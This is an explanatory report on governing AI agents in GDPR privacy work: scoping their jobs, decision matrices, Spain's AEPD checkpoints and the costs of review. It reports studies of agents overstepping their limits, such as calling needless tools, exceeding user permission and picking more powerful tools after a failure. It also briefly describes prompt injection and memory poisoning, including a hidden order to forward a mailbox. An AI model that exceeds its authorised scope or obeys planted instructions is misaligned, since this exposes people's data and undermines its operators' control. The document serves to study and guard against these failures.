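# Governing AI agents in privacy work: scope, decision limits and human oversight

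## Privacy work and what an AI agent does in it

Privacy operations are the recurring work by which an organisation meets its duties under data-protection law. Staff answer people's requests for their data, check new products for privacy risks, honour opt-outs, keep registers and report data breaches. In Europe, most of these duties come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Organisations have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as search, email or database access. Before an agent starts work, someone has to decide what it may read, what it may change and when it must stop and involve a person. These are legal decisions as well as engineering ones, because the organisation is responsible for whatever the agent does with people's data.

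### The tasks and their deadlines

Much of the work begins with a message from a member of the public. The Hungarian data-protection regulator, NAIH, lists what a person can ask for under the GDPR: a free copy of their data, its correction, its deletion, a restriction on its use, or its transfer elsewhere. People can also object to a use of their data.

When a former customer of an online shoe shop asks for a copy of everything the shop holds on her, she is making an access request. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains the procedure in *Right of access* (2025). The shop first checks whether it has any data about her. If it has none, it only has to tell her so. If it has some, it confirms this, supplies the data and explains what it does with them. The shop must answer without undue delay and within one month. It can take two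 more months if the request is complex, but it must tell her the reason within the first month. In its guide for small businesses, *Respect individuals' rights*, the EDPB also advises organisations to log each request and its answer, and to record their reasoning when they do not reply.

A deletion request has the same one-month deadline but requires a different kind of judgement. The shop can erase the customer's browsing history, but tax law may require it to keep her invoices. In that case, it must tell her which part of her request it is refusing and why.

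A privacy team does an impact assessment before a system goes into use. Suppose a supermarket wants cameras that estimate shoppers' ages at the self-checkout. The team describes what data the cameras collect, checks whether the store needs it, works out what could go wrong (the cameras misjudge an adult's age, or the store keeps the images too long) and records the safeguards. This is a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the GDPR, which requires one where a use of data is likely to put people at high risk.

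Handling consent and opt-outs mostly means making systems follow a person's choice. When a reader of a news site declines advertising cookies, the site has to keep the advertisers' trackers from loading. Providing the button is easy, but the refusal must also reach every system behind it, including those of outside firms.

The record of processing is a register of the organisation's uses of personal data. Its entry for payroll would give the purpose, the kinds of data (salaries, bank details), the recipients (the bank, the tax office) and how long the organisation keeps the data. If the personnel department buys a new recruitment tool, the register needs a new entry.

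Privacy work also includes responding to breaches. A breach occurs when a security failure leads to personal data being stolen, lost, altered or sent to the wrong person. Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, gives the organisation 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, where feasible. A later notice must explain the delay. If a payroll clerk emails the salary list to a stranger on Friday at four and notices at once, the deadline is Monday at four. The lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* that the organisation must notify the regulator if a breach puts people at risk, and must also notify those people if the risk is high.

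The 72-hour deadline still applies for now, but the European Commission has proposed extending it to 96 hours in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks could not begin until the Parliament had settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

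### Who answers for the work

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is legally responsible for that use. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. For example, a shoe shop is a controller, and the company it hires to host its customer database is a processor. If the hosting company suffers a breach, it must tell the shop without undue delay.

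Many organisations must also appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law, monitors whether the organisation follows it and deals with the regulator. The organisation may not tell the officer how to do this job. The role is advisory, so if the officer warns against a new system and the board goes ahead anyway, the organisation is responsible.

An AI agent holds none of these roles, because the GDPR's definitions cover only people, companies and public bodies. When the shop's agent sends one customer's file to another customer, the shop has had a breach. If an outside vendor runs the agent for the shop, the vendor will usually be a processor, and the shop needs a contract that binds the vendor to the shop's instructions.

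### Chatbot, workflow and agent

People use the word "agent" loosely, so it helps to follow one request through three kinds of software. Suppose the former customer sends the shop an ordinary email from a new email account. She asks for a copy of her data and asks the shop to correct her postal address, which is out of date.

A staff member using a chatbot pastes in the email and gets back a summary and a draft reply. They then do everything else, including searching the systems, gathering the files, correcting the address and sending the reply. Khatib (2026), in *What Is an AI Privacy Agent?*, written for the privacy-software vendor DataGrail, calls this kind of tool a copilot. It responds when asked, and the person decides what to do next.

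A fixed automated workflow can act, but only by following steps that developers set in advance. When a customer fills in a web form, for example, the software opens a case, looks up her email address in three named databases and sends the combined results to a reviewer. Anyone who reads the rules can predict what it will do, which is very useful in compliance work. The workflow fails in this case because the customer did not use the form, and even if she had, her new email address matches nothing in the databases.

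An agent starts from the goal. The model reads the email and identifies two requests in it. It searches the order system by name, finds her old email address in a support ticket, and searches again under that address, a step nobody wrote in advance. Each search is a tool call, in which the model produces a structured instruction, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. The agent can also keep a memory, meaning stored notes on which systems it has searched and what it found, so that a case can run over several days. If the shop has given it permission to write to the customer database, it can change the address itself.

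This flexibility makes agents appealing, but it also creates risk. The agent linked an unfamiliar email account to an existing customer's file, whereas the fixed workflow would have returned an empty file. The link is helpful if the writer is that customer, but if she is an impostor, the agent has assembled someone else's purchase history for her and is about to change the delivery address.

Caitlin Andrews, reporting for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), also writes that agents differ from earlier generative AI because they act on the decisions they make. She cites a report by the OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, a group of security researchers, which found that this makes several known weaknesses worse. When a model invents a fact in a draft, a reader can correct it, but an agent may act on the invented fact. An attacker can plant false information in the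 agent's stored notes ("memory poisoning") or hide instructions in text the agent will read ("prompt injection"). An agent that handles access requests is exposed to hidden instructions because it has to read mail from strangers.

The OWASP report recommends reducing the agent's privileges. This follows the principle security engineers call least privilege, which is to give a system only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Papi Menon of Cisco made the same point to the IAPP: "You wouldn't give a contractor keys to your entire building." Lindsay Finch, who heads privacy at Salesforce, recommended starting agents on low-risk tasks and adding harder ones as trust grows, as one would with a new employee.

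### Reading personal data in order to protect them

Least privilege is awkward to apply in privacy work. An agent that answers access requests may need to search personnel files, mailboxes, support tickets and the sales database, because the person's data could be in any of them. Searching those systems also requires access to the data they hold about other people.

All of that is processing under the GDPR, which covers practically anything done with personal data, including looking at them. The agent's own operation therefore falls under the rules it helps the company follow. It needs a defined purpose and a legal basis, which is one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits a use of data. The duty to answer requests can be the legal basis for the search, but it would be hard to use the same basis for keeping the files afterwards to improve the agent's performance. A search of staff email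 will turn up sick notes and union correspondence, which are special category data. The GDPR protects such data, which also include data on religion and sexuality, more strictly. The agent belongs in the record of processing. It will often need its own impact assessment, especially if it searches a whole workforce's email. The log of the agent's actions is also a new store of personal data, and somebody has to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

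Kimberly Nyitray, in *Privacy governance was not built for agents*, points out that most privacy frameworks rest on the assumption that an organisation can define its purposes in advance, map where the data go, establish a legal basis before it collects anything, and count on a human to make or approve the decisions. A fixed workflow fits that assumption well, but an agent that chooses its route while it works does not, because nobody can map its data flows in advance. Nyitray concludes that the existing approach is inadequate. It seems enough to conclude that an organisation can still set the limits within which the agent works, even though nobody can list its steps beforehand.

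The agent's scope puts that boundary in writing. It states the agent's task, its systems, its permitted inputs and outputs, and its owner, the person in the organisation who is responsible for it. "Handle privacy requests" is a poor task description because an agent could treat it as permission to open the payroll system, or to delete the account of someone who only wanted a copy of their data. "Search the order system and the support desk for data about a requester whose identity staff have confirmed, and draft a reply" is much better because it names two systems and one input condition, and leaves out sending and deleting.

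Within the scope, the organisation sorts what the agent may do into three categories. An autonomous action is one the agent completes without prior human review, such as opening a case and noting the deadline. An approval action is one the agent proposes and a person must accept before it takes effect, such as sending the finished file to the customer. In an escalation, the agent stops and hands the whole matter to a person to decide, for example when the customer's solicitor sends a letter threatening to sue. The table that assigns actions and conditions to these categories is called a decision matrix, and Khatib holds that every agent needs one in writing. The GDPR limits how the organisation can fill it in, because it restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are made without meaningful human involvement.

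### What is on sale, and who uses it

Vendors already sell agents for this work, but they differ in how much they leave to staff. According to Khatib, DataGrail's agent, Vera, fills in risk assessments, classifies cookies and carries tasks through until they are ready for approval, but never takes the final step without a privacy professional's oversight. MineOS (2026) advertises less human involvement. After an access request, its agent takes the raw records from a company's systems, removes items such as payment details and internal identifiers, and turns the rest into a readable report "without requiring manual intervention". The customer writes the instructions once, and the software applies them to every request. As described, the product resembles a fixed workflow with a model inside it more than an agent that chooses its own steps. MineOS argues that uniform rules are easier to defend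 before a regulator than the discretion of individual reviewers. Uniform rules do make decisions more consistent, but a wrong instruction would affect every request it applied to.

Most privacy teams do not use AI agents. The best figures come from ISACA, a professional association for people in IT security, audit and governance. In its *State of Privacy 2026* survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, only 13% said they use AI in their privacy function. ISACA reported 11% for the previous year and 8% for the year before that in *63 percent of privacy professionals find their jobs more stressful now*. The question covers any kind of AI, so agents can account for only part of the 13%.

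Resistance to using AI for privacy tasks is weakening faster than use is growing. ISACA found that the share of respondents with no plans to use it fell from 36% in 2024 to 26% in 2026, and that 38% now plan to start within twelve months. That 38% may overstate how many will start, because 36% had plans to start a year earlier and use then rose by two percentage points.

Privacy teams are under pressure to automate. The median team in the ISACA survey shrank from eight people to five in a year, and half of the respondents expect a smaller budget. Companies as a whole are also further along in adopting agents than their privacy teams. In Forrester's *Five Privacy Trends To Consider For Data Privacy Day 2026*, 24% of generative AI decision-makers said their firm had agents in production, and another 50% said it was piloting them. Those respondents work with AI for a living, so the comparison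 probably overstates how far ahead companies are.

Two smaller surveys suggest what holds privacy teams back from using AI. *The State of AI in Data Privacy* (2026), part of the firm Assemble's *Decision Intelligence Benchmark* series, surveyed 26 privacy leaders. Of these, 19% expected AI to automate at least 40% of their function's work within two years, the highest share among eleven business functions but only five people. Just 8%, or two people, had moderate or significant trust in public tools such as ChatGPT, while 46% had that much trust in the AI features of business software. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) polled the audience at one of its own events and found that 60% did not yet use generative AI for access requests or data review, although 57% named time as their biggest difficulty in reviewing large volumes of data. Nearly 70% said they would be most comfortable using it with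 either guidance from a regulator or clear human oversight with legal sign-off.

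## A published scheme: the written job and the three-way decision matrix

Daniel Barber's *Guardrails & Governance* (2026) offers privacy teams a seven-step scheme for writing down an agent's job and its limits. Barber works for DataGrail, which sells the Vera agent, and wrote the guide for legal and security chiefs who want to try AI agents but don't know where to start. The team defines the agent's job, sorts its decisions into three categories, sets risk thresholds, restricts its access to data, logs its actions, assigns people to oversee it and ties it to a business result. Barber thinks the result should fit on one page and that a team needing more space doesn't have an operating model yet.

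### Writing the job down

Barber's example of a vague job is "Support DSR processing". A DSR is a data subject request, such as an access or deletion request. The narrow alternative is "Aggregate system level data for verified DSRs, compile structured output, and flag exceptions". Barber also wants the team to document five things before deployment: the workflow the agent owns, the systems it works with, the inputs it can access, the outputs it may produce and the business objective. The table compares the two jobs on those five fields and adds a possible full entry for the online shoe shop.

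| Field | Vague job | Narrow job | Possible entry for the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Any part of handling a request | Gathering and compiling data, flagging exceptions | Access requests only, from confirmed identity to draft file |
| Systems | No limit | No names, only "system level data" | Order system and support desk, read-only |
| Inputs | No limit | Verified requests | The confirmed request, plus records matching the customer's number or confirmed email addresses |
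| Outputs | No limit | A structured file and flags | A draft file and a list of exceptions, both sent to the reviewer; no messages to customers, no deletions |
| Objective | None | None | A complete draft within ten days of the request |

The most useful word in the narrow job is "verified", because it means the search cannot begin until someone has checked who is asking, which protects against impostors. The verbs "aggregate", "compile" and "flag" also help because they do not cover refusing, deleting or sending.

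But the narrow sentence fills only three of the five fields. "System level data" could come from any system the company runs, and the sentence gives no objective. "Flag exceptions" also needs a list of exceptions, such as two customers with the same name or a database that is offline during the search.

The systems field is the hardest to fill in for access requests, because the law calls for a full answer. If the agent may search only the order system and the support desk, but the marketing database also holds a profile of the customer, the shop will send her an incomplete file. The record of processing is a sensible source for the list of systems, if someone keeps the record up to date.

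### Barber's three categories

Barber calls the categories fully autonomous, conditional and escalated. Conditional decisions are the approval actions of the previous section.

The tasks the agent may do on its own are mostly clerical. It may track deadlines, send status updates, pre-fill assessment templates and flag missing metadata, such as a database with no recorded owner. Status updates can still disclose personal information. A message saying "we are still collecting your orders", sent to an impostor, confirms that the person being impersonated is a customer.

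Barber requires approval for denying a person's request, for risk scores above a set threshold in a DPIA, and for changes to consent rules that affect tracking. These decisions can do more damage, because a wrong refusal deprives someone of a legal right and a wrong consent rule could load advertising trackers for every visitor who declined them.

The escalation examples are problems with cross-border transfers, the processing of children's data, the detection of sensitive data, and conflicting interpretations of the rules.

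Several of these entries can't be applied until the team sets thresholds. Barber writes that a person may be comfortable saying that something "feels risky", but an agent needs a boundary it can measure. The team has to define high, medium and low risk, list the kinds of data and the countries that require extra review, and decide how large a potential loss must be before executives are told. Barber suggests taking these criteria from the company's existing risk register and gives no values.

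### Why a vague job raises risk

Barber asserts that a vague scope raises risk and a narrow, measurable one lowers it, but does not explain any of the several mechanisms behind this.

An engineer has to set up the agent's accounts before the first request arrives, but "Support DSR processing" doesn't specify which systems it will need. A missing permission could stall a request that has a legal deadline, so the easy choice is to grant access to every system. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, observes that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. A misdirected agent can then reach far more data than the request requires.

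A vaguely written job also causes a legal problem. Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. "Support DSR processing" could cover both searching for a customer's orders and compiling a list of customers who make a lot of requests. Because it excludes almost nothing, nobody can use it to check whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose.

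The same article requires data minimisation, which means using no more data than the purpose needs. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber recommends that organisations assess every field and feed an agent can reach before they deploy it. Webber asks, for example, whether a purchasing agent needs entire litigation files or whether a risk score for each supplier would do. The shoe shop's agent needs a customer number to find her orders, but not her card number. Nobody can make that judgement for a job defined as loosely as "support". Webber adds that if an agent drifts into new purposes, the organisation may need a different legal basis, and may also have to tell people about the new use and carry out an impact assessment.

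A vague job also makes it hard to say what counts as an error. If the agent drafts a letter refusing a request, that is plainly a mistake under the narrow job, because refusals are not among its outputs, but under the vague job it might be helpful initiative. Barber wants teams to track the error rate and to log every action so that they can trace each one to a policy or rule. Both require a rule to compare the action with.

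For each test task in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote down what would complete it and which actions would exceed the user's permission. In one task, the user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human judge thought this exceeded the user's permission and an AI judge thought it was fine, because they disagreed about what "dates" covered.

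Planted instructions do more harm when the agent has more tools. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an agent that only has to summarise an email and so doesn't need tools to send, forward or delete messages. If it has those tools and the email contains a hidden order to forward the mailbox, the only remaining defence is that the model might refuse. Without a forwarding tool, the agent cannot carry out the order. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that broad access helps agents finish tasks but increases the damage one planted instruction can do, while narrow scopes reduce autonomy and add overhead. An attacker can also still misuse whatever a narrowly scoped agent is allowed to do.

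In privacy work, reading data can be as harmful as changing it, which security teams may overlook. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of planted instructions in network management, one defence blocked the tool for making high-impact configuration changes but left the tools for reading sensitive information available. Every attack aimed at that information succeeded, so the defence did no better than having none. A privacy agent with read-only access to all personnel files has the same weakness.

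Finally, a vague job tends to have no owner. Barber notes that privacy is usually part of the legal or compliance department, often without clear authority over other departments' systems. If the agent sends out a bad file, the privacy team can blame IT for the permissions, and IT can say that nobody told it what the agent was for. Barber's guide covers ownership in the sixth step, but ownership would be better placed beside the five fields, since a scope that nobody owns will soon be out of date.

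### What experiments have found

Several teams tested parts of this reasoning in 2026, but none compared two job descriptions for a privacy agent, so the evidence is indirect.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, came closest. They gave seven models simulated access to private data in eight settings, including personnel systems and healthcare. Each setting had six tools, each of which returned particular kinds of personal data. The researchers wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of every request, keeping the minimum set of tools needed to answer it the same. The models called almost exactly the tools they needed when the wording was precise, but 2.7 times as many when it was vague. For instance, when a user asked for an update on their finances, an agent fetched the current-account balance, which the researchers considered sufficient, but also the savings balance, recent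 transactions, bank cards and the account holder's personal details.

This count is strict, since someone who asks about their finances may well want to see their savings. In the study, people judged 340 of the extra calls and considered 93% unwanted when the request was precise, but only 64% when it was vague. So a minority of the measured excess was reasonable guesswork.

To explain the pattern, the team supposes that a model behaves as if missing a needed tool were *k* times as bad as calling a needless one. Such a model calls any tool whose chance of being needed is above 1/(1 + *k*), which is 20% if *k* is 4. Vague wording makes more tools look plausible, so more of them pass the threshold. This interpretation fits the results, but the researchers did not verify that models work this way internally.

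They also varied the number of tools available to the agent. As it rose from 4 to 24, the excess grew, then levelled off at about twice the tools needed. Most of the tools added after that point were unrelated to the request. A smaller test used two models, moderate or vague wording, and only related tools. The models called 3.6 times as many tools as they needed when they had ten available, and 4.2 times as many with fifteen. Increasing the number to twenty made no clear difference. The smaller test is closer to privacy work, because a company's systems often hold related data about the same people.

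Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested a written scope directly, although with programming agents. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 76 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether they included a block of text stating what the user had agreed to. Removing the block raised the share of runs in which the agent overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1% with one underlying model, from 3.9% to 21.1% with a second, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with a third. The researchers had selected these tasks by hand. When they varied the wording, the files and other features at the same time, the 17.1-point effect shrank to 2.6 points. A written scope therefore probably helps, but how much depends heavily on the task.

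The software around the model made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which is built to ask before it continues.

Agents also make more mistakes when an instruction is vague about the object than when it is vague about the action. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 32 versions of each of 69 server-maintenance tasks. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and how far a mistake could spread. Among the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% did the right thing and nothing more when the instruction named the object in full, but only 8.6% did when it used a phrase like "the old one". Vagueness about the action lowered the figure less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when there were signs that a mistake would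 hit a shared live system (64.0% of runs) as when the stakes were low (65.5%). A privacy team should therefore take particular care to identify the person. "Delete the duplicate customer record" states the action clearly, but it is dangerous because it doesn't specify which record to delete.

Agents overstep for other reasons too. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran four models on their benchmark of 286 tasks, and agents exceeded their permission in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Vague scope is one of fourteen kinds of pressure in the benchmark, but the researchers give no separate rate for it. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their permission in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, and the researchers want studies with real users before anyone treats asking as the cause. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that most of the eleven models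 tested sometimes picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, and did so much more often after a tool had failed. An agent whose search of the support desk times out might therefore use an administrator's export instead, if it has access to one.

These experiments all used simulated systems, and most varied individual requests rather than a standing job description that an agent works under for months. The results support the direction of Barber's claim, since agents given looser instructions reach further. Nobody appears to have measured how much harm this causes in a real privacy team.

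### Enforcing the scope in software

Telling an agent its scope does not guarantee that it will stay within it. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models a list of the tools they were allowed to use, forbade all others, and set them 200 tasks designed to tempt them to use forbidden tools. One task was worded as an urgent order from the chief financial officer to override the access controls and issue a refund. All three models chose forbidden tools, at rates from 4% to 37%. These were small models, and the test forced them to pick some tool, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use of current models.

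Uppala then moved the limit from the prompt to a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The agent presents a digital token that identifies its role. The proxy looks up what that role may use and shows the agent only those tools. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks again, in case the model has invented a tool name or picked one up from a planted instruction. Forbidden calls fell to zero because the software made them impossible.

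How well this works depends on the list. In the *OverAct* tests, a list of exactly the right tools removed the excess, but when the researchers added unnecessary tools, the models used them roughly in proportion. Instructing the models to access the minimum data reduced the excess but also caused them to miss some tools they needed. Asking them to justify each call made matters slightly worse. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that models treated their own reasons as permission to act, and that results improved when the models had to delete unjustified calls before acting. A privacy team shouldn't count an agent's written explanation as a safeguard.

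A fixed list is also limited because the right tools change as a case progresses. The shop's agent should not be able to send a file on the first day, but somebody will want to send it eventually. Iyer and Babu propose showing a risky tool only when the task currently needs it and trusted evidence of permission exists. The "send" tool could appear once the shop's identity system has confirmed the customer and a reviewer has accepted the file. The evidence must come from the identity system and the reviewer, never from the text of an email, since anyone can write "my identity has been confirmed". When the researchers let planted text forge the evidence, the defence collapsed.

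Iyer and Babu sort tools into low, medium and high risk by whether an action can be undone, whether outsiders can see it and whether it transfers something of value. They put read-only tools in the lowest tier. Privacy teams would have to change that, because just opening a colleague's medical file is a serious act in their work.

Software can also check whether an agent stays within its assigned goal. Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University and former adviser to the UK's data-protection regulator, gives an example in an IAPP article. A user asks an agent to schedule a follow-up with a doctor. The agent finds a discharge note that mentions diabetes and labels the mailbox "endocrinology" to help with later sorting. The user didn't ask for this label, which creates special category data. Navaie proposes that the platform store the goal as an object it can inspect, a "purpose lock".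 When the agent's plan goes beyond the goal, the platform would check whether the new purpose has a legal basis and is compatible with the original one. It would then block the step, ask the user for fresh consent or refer the question to a person.

Researchers have built parts of this. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes software that turns each request into a short-lived certificate. A tool the agent could normally use stays unavailable unless the current request justifies the tool's effect. The certificate does not prove that later uses of the data will respect the purpose. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a check that compares each tool call with a list of declared purposes and the categories of data each one needs. *Purpose IR* (2026) limits which information an agent may keep for later reuse. For example, the shop's agent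 may have to read a whole support ticket to find an old email address, but that does not entitle it to remember the complaint.

Checks on tools and data categories are fairly mechanical. Deciding whether a new step still serves the original purpose takes interpretation, and a program can get it wrong. The stricter controls are therefore best placed on tools and data categories, with the purpose check as an additional layer.

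### Choosing a category by cost

Barber gives examples for each category but no method for sorting a new action. A simple calculation of expected costs provides one.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets an action wrong and *L* the loss if it does. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If a person reviews the action first, the review costs *c*, and the reviewer catches a share *r* of the errors. The expected cost becomes *c* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*, since some errors still get through. Approval is cheaper when

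*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*

which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a review costs €20 in staff time, a file sent to the wrong customer costs €5,000, and reviewers catch 80% of such errors. The threshold is 20 / (0.8 × 5,000) = 0.005, or 0.5%, so review pays for itself if the agent misdirects more than one file in 200. For a wrong internal reminder that costs €50 to sort out, the threshold is 50%, so the agent can send reminders without review even if it gets many of them wrong.

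Escalation fits into the same framework. A person now does the whole job, at a higher cost *h*, and makes mistakes of their own with probability *q*. The expected cost is *h* + *q* × *L*. Escalation beats approval when

((1 − *r*) × *p* − *q*) × *L* > *h* − *c*

Handing a case to the specialist is justified when the expected loss from errors a reviewer would miss, minus the expected loss from the specialist's own errors, exceeds the extra labour cost. If the specialist's time costs €150 and the specialist errs in 0.5% of cases, this threshold is *p* = 15.5%. The agent should then act alone when its error chance is below 0.5%, ask for approval between 0.5% and 15.5%, and hand over above that. If the loss were €100,000, for example because the file contains medical records, the two thresholds would drop to 0.025% and 3.15%.

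The result depends heavily on *r*. If reviewers catch only 10% of errors instead of 80%, and the other figures from the €5,000 example stay the same, approval is never the cheapest option, because review costs money and prevents few errors. The agent should then act alone up to an error chance of 3.5% and hand over above it. A later section covers how many errors reviewers actually catch.

The other inputs are also hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that the chance of error is below 0.5%, a team needs about 600 representative test cases in a row without an error, and many companies do not get that many access requests in a year. An average can also hide differences between groups. If an agent is nearly perfect on ordinary customers but poor on those who have changed their names, the two groups need separate entries in the matrix. The loss *L* should include the harm to the person whose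 data was misdirected, or the company will set it too low for people who never complain. If the mistake is in a rule the agent applies to everyone, the loss covers many files rather than one.

Legal duties override the cost calculation. Where the law requires a person to take part in a decision, a low error rate does not remove that duty. Spain's data-protection regulator has published guidance on when a person must approve. Requesters also have a right to a lawful answer, whatever it costs to prepare, even if the calculation might favour letting the agent refuse requests that seem hopeless.

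### Problems with the scheme

The guide comes from a company that sells privacy agents, and Barber gives no evidence for it, such as trial results, error rates or an account of a customer that used the scheme. Barber has an interest in making deployment look manageable, and the one-page limit may reflect that. A retailer operating in thirty countries could fill a page with the jurisdictions that require extra review. Still, most of the advice would be sound whoever gave it, and some makes the product harder to sell, such as the advice not to deploy an agent that cannot be tied to efficiency, lower risk or a stronger legal defence.

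The design of the matrix is a bigger problem. Barber's autonomous and approval lists consist mainly of tasks, such as tracking a deadline or refusing a request, while the escalation list consists of conditions, such as the presence of children's data. A single case can easily match both. When a parent requests a copy of a child's data, tracking the deadline is autonomous but children's data call for escalation, and the guide has no rule for resolving the conflict.

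The obvious fix is to list actions and conditions separately and apply the strictest category that matches. Sending a finished file would normally need approval, but if the file concerned a child, a person would decide whether to send it. The one exception is that the agent should keep tracking the deadline after it hands over a case, because the one-month legal time limit keeps running while the case waits in somebody's queue.

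Some of the conditions are also far too broad. Barber would escalate whenever the agent detects sensitive data. When an employee asks for a copy of everything the employer holds on them, the search might return 500 documents. If each has a 1% chance of mentioning an illness, a trade union or something similar, and the documents are independent, the chance that at least one does is 99.3%. Almost every employee's request would go to a person, so the agent would not be sorting them. A multinational might have the same problem with cross-border transfers.

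A better condition would depend on whose data they are and what the agent is about to do with them. An employee's own sick notes belong in the file they asked for, so the agent need not stop the whole case when it finds them. If the same email thread contains a colleague's sick note, the agent could hold back that one document for a person to review and continue with the rest. It should also stop before it creates new sensitive data, since the scheduling agent created such data when it labelled the mailbox.

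Barber does give teams a way to discover such problems by telling them to track how often the agent escalates. A team that sees 95% of employee requests escalated will know that the condition is too broad. A very low rate is harder to interpret, because the cases may have been simple or the agent may have missed the difficult ones. Someone has to check a sample of the cases the agent did not escalate to find out which.

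## The Spanish regulator's guidance on when a person must approve

Barber names some actions that need approval but gives no general test for finding others. Spain's data-protection regulator, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), offers one in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), which is written for any organisation that uses AI agents on personal data. Much of it lists measures an organisation could adopt. The AEPD warns against accumulating these without evidence that each one works, which it calls "security theatre".

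### Setting autonomy for each use of data

The guidance's firmest requirement is that the controller decide how much autonomy the agent has in each processing activity, meaning each use of personal data for a particular purpose, such as running payroll or answering access requests. The controller must consider the context, the purpose, the risk to people and the law on automated decisions, then justify its choice with evidence and document it.

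One agent can serve several activities, so approving the agent as a whole is not enough. The shoe shop might let its agent classify cookies without approval but require a person to approve everything it does with deletion requests.

The AEPD describes four levels of autonomy. The agent can propose steps that a person carries out, work jointly with a person, act but seek approval, or act while a person observes. Barber's matrix sorts single actions, while these levels describe a whole activity. A team can use both by setting a default level for the activity and listing exceptions in the matrix.

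The AEPD suggests gathering evidence through "golden testing", which means running the agent on prepared cases with known correct results and repeating the test after every change. The shop could use fifty old access requests whose files staff have already checked. The AEPD also suggests starting with low-risk activities and a limited number of cases.

### Four kinds of checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point at which the agent must wait for a person's approval. The AEPD wants organisations to define checkpoints when they design the system. It suggests four kinds, and a team may add others: high-impact actions, irreversible actions, atypical behaviour and limits set by users.

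High-impact actions include editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields such as health or law, and doing anything that could make the organisation liable. Examples in privacy work are refusing a deletion request and deciding that a breach is too minor to report. Read literally, the liability test covers almost everything, since even a late reply to an access request breaches the GDPR. A team could narrow it to actions that grant, refuse or limit someone's rights. The AEPD adds that if an agent finds a user's login details in its memory, it should ask before using them for a critical step.

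The AEPD's examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. When a customer asks the shop to erase her account, the agent can find the records and mark the invoices that tax law may require the shop to keep, but a person should check the list before anything is deleted. The AEPD also tells controllers to consider making some actions reversible. The shop could hide the account for a week before erasing it, if both steps fit within the one-month deadline. The agent could then hide the account on its own and ask for approval only before erasing it.

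A disclosure has no such halfway stage, because nobody can undo it once a stranger has read a customer's file. A person should therefore check the file and the recipient before the agent sends anything. But "sending communications" also covers the status updates that Barber lets agents send on their own, and reviewers would be overwhelmed if they had to approve every acknowledgement. A reasonable compromise is for ordinary software to send a fixed text containing nothing from the customer's file, and for a person to approve any message the model writes.

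The AEPD gives two examples of atypical behaviour: an agent that opens a database outside its scope of work, and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Software should block the database access if the scope excludes it. The checkpoint is more useful for actions that are permitted but unusual, such as assembling a customer's file ten times the usual size. A person should check that file because the agent may have merged two people with the same name, or the file may be large because the customer has been with the company for thirty years. This checkpoint needs a baseline, which a company that gets a dozen requests a year will struggle to establish.

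Finally, users can set limits of their own, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. In a privacy team, the officer in charge might ask to see every file that goes to a former employee who is suing the company. These limits add to the organisation's own, so a user can tighten the rules but should not be able to loosen them.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has an almost identical list. Its first version, from January, already had the four kinds and the delivery route. The AEPD's guidance followed in February and cites the framework, so the AEPD probably took the list from there. The match therefore adds little support for the list, and neither agency offers evidence that these checkpoints catch harmful actions.

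IMDA describes companies that sort actions in a similar way. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now resolves 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The agent needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not touch the remaining 10%. The question about realistic review is a useful addition to the Spanish list. However, reversibility would need careful scoring in privacy work. Dayos counts staff requests for access to systems as fully reversible, but withdrawing access does not make a colleague forget the personal data they have read.

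### Reviewers who can change the outcome

A checkpoint does little good if the reviewer cannot do the job. The AEPD lists what to look for when judging whether human supervision is effective. The table adds ways the shoe shop could fall short.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How the shop could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to alter the outcome | Staff can click "approve", but only a manager can stop a file |
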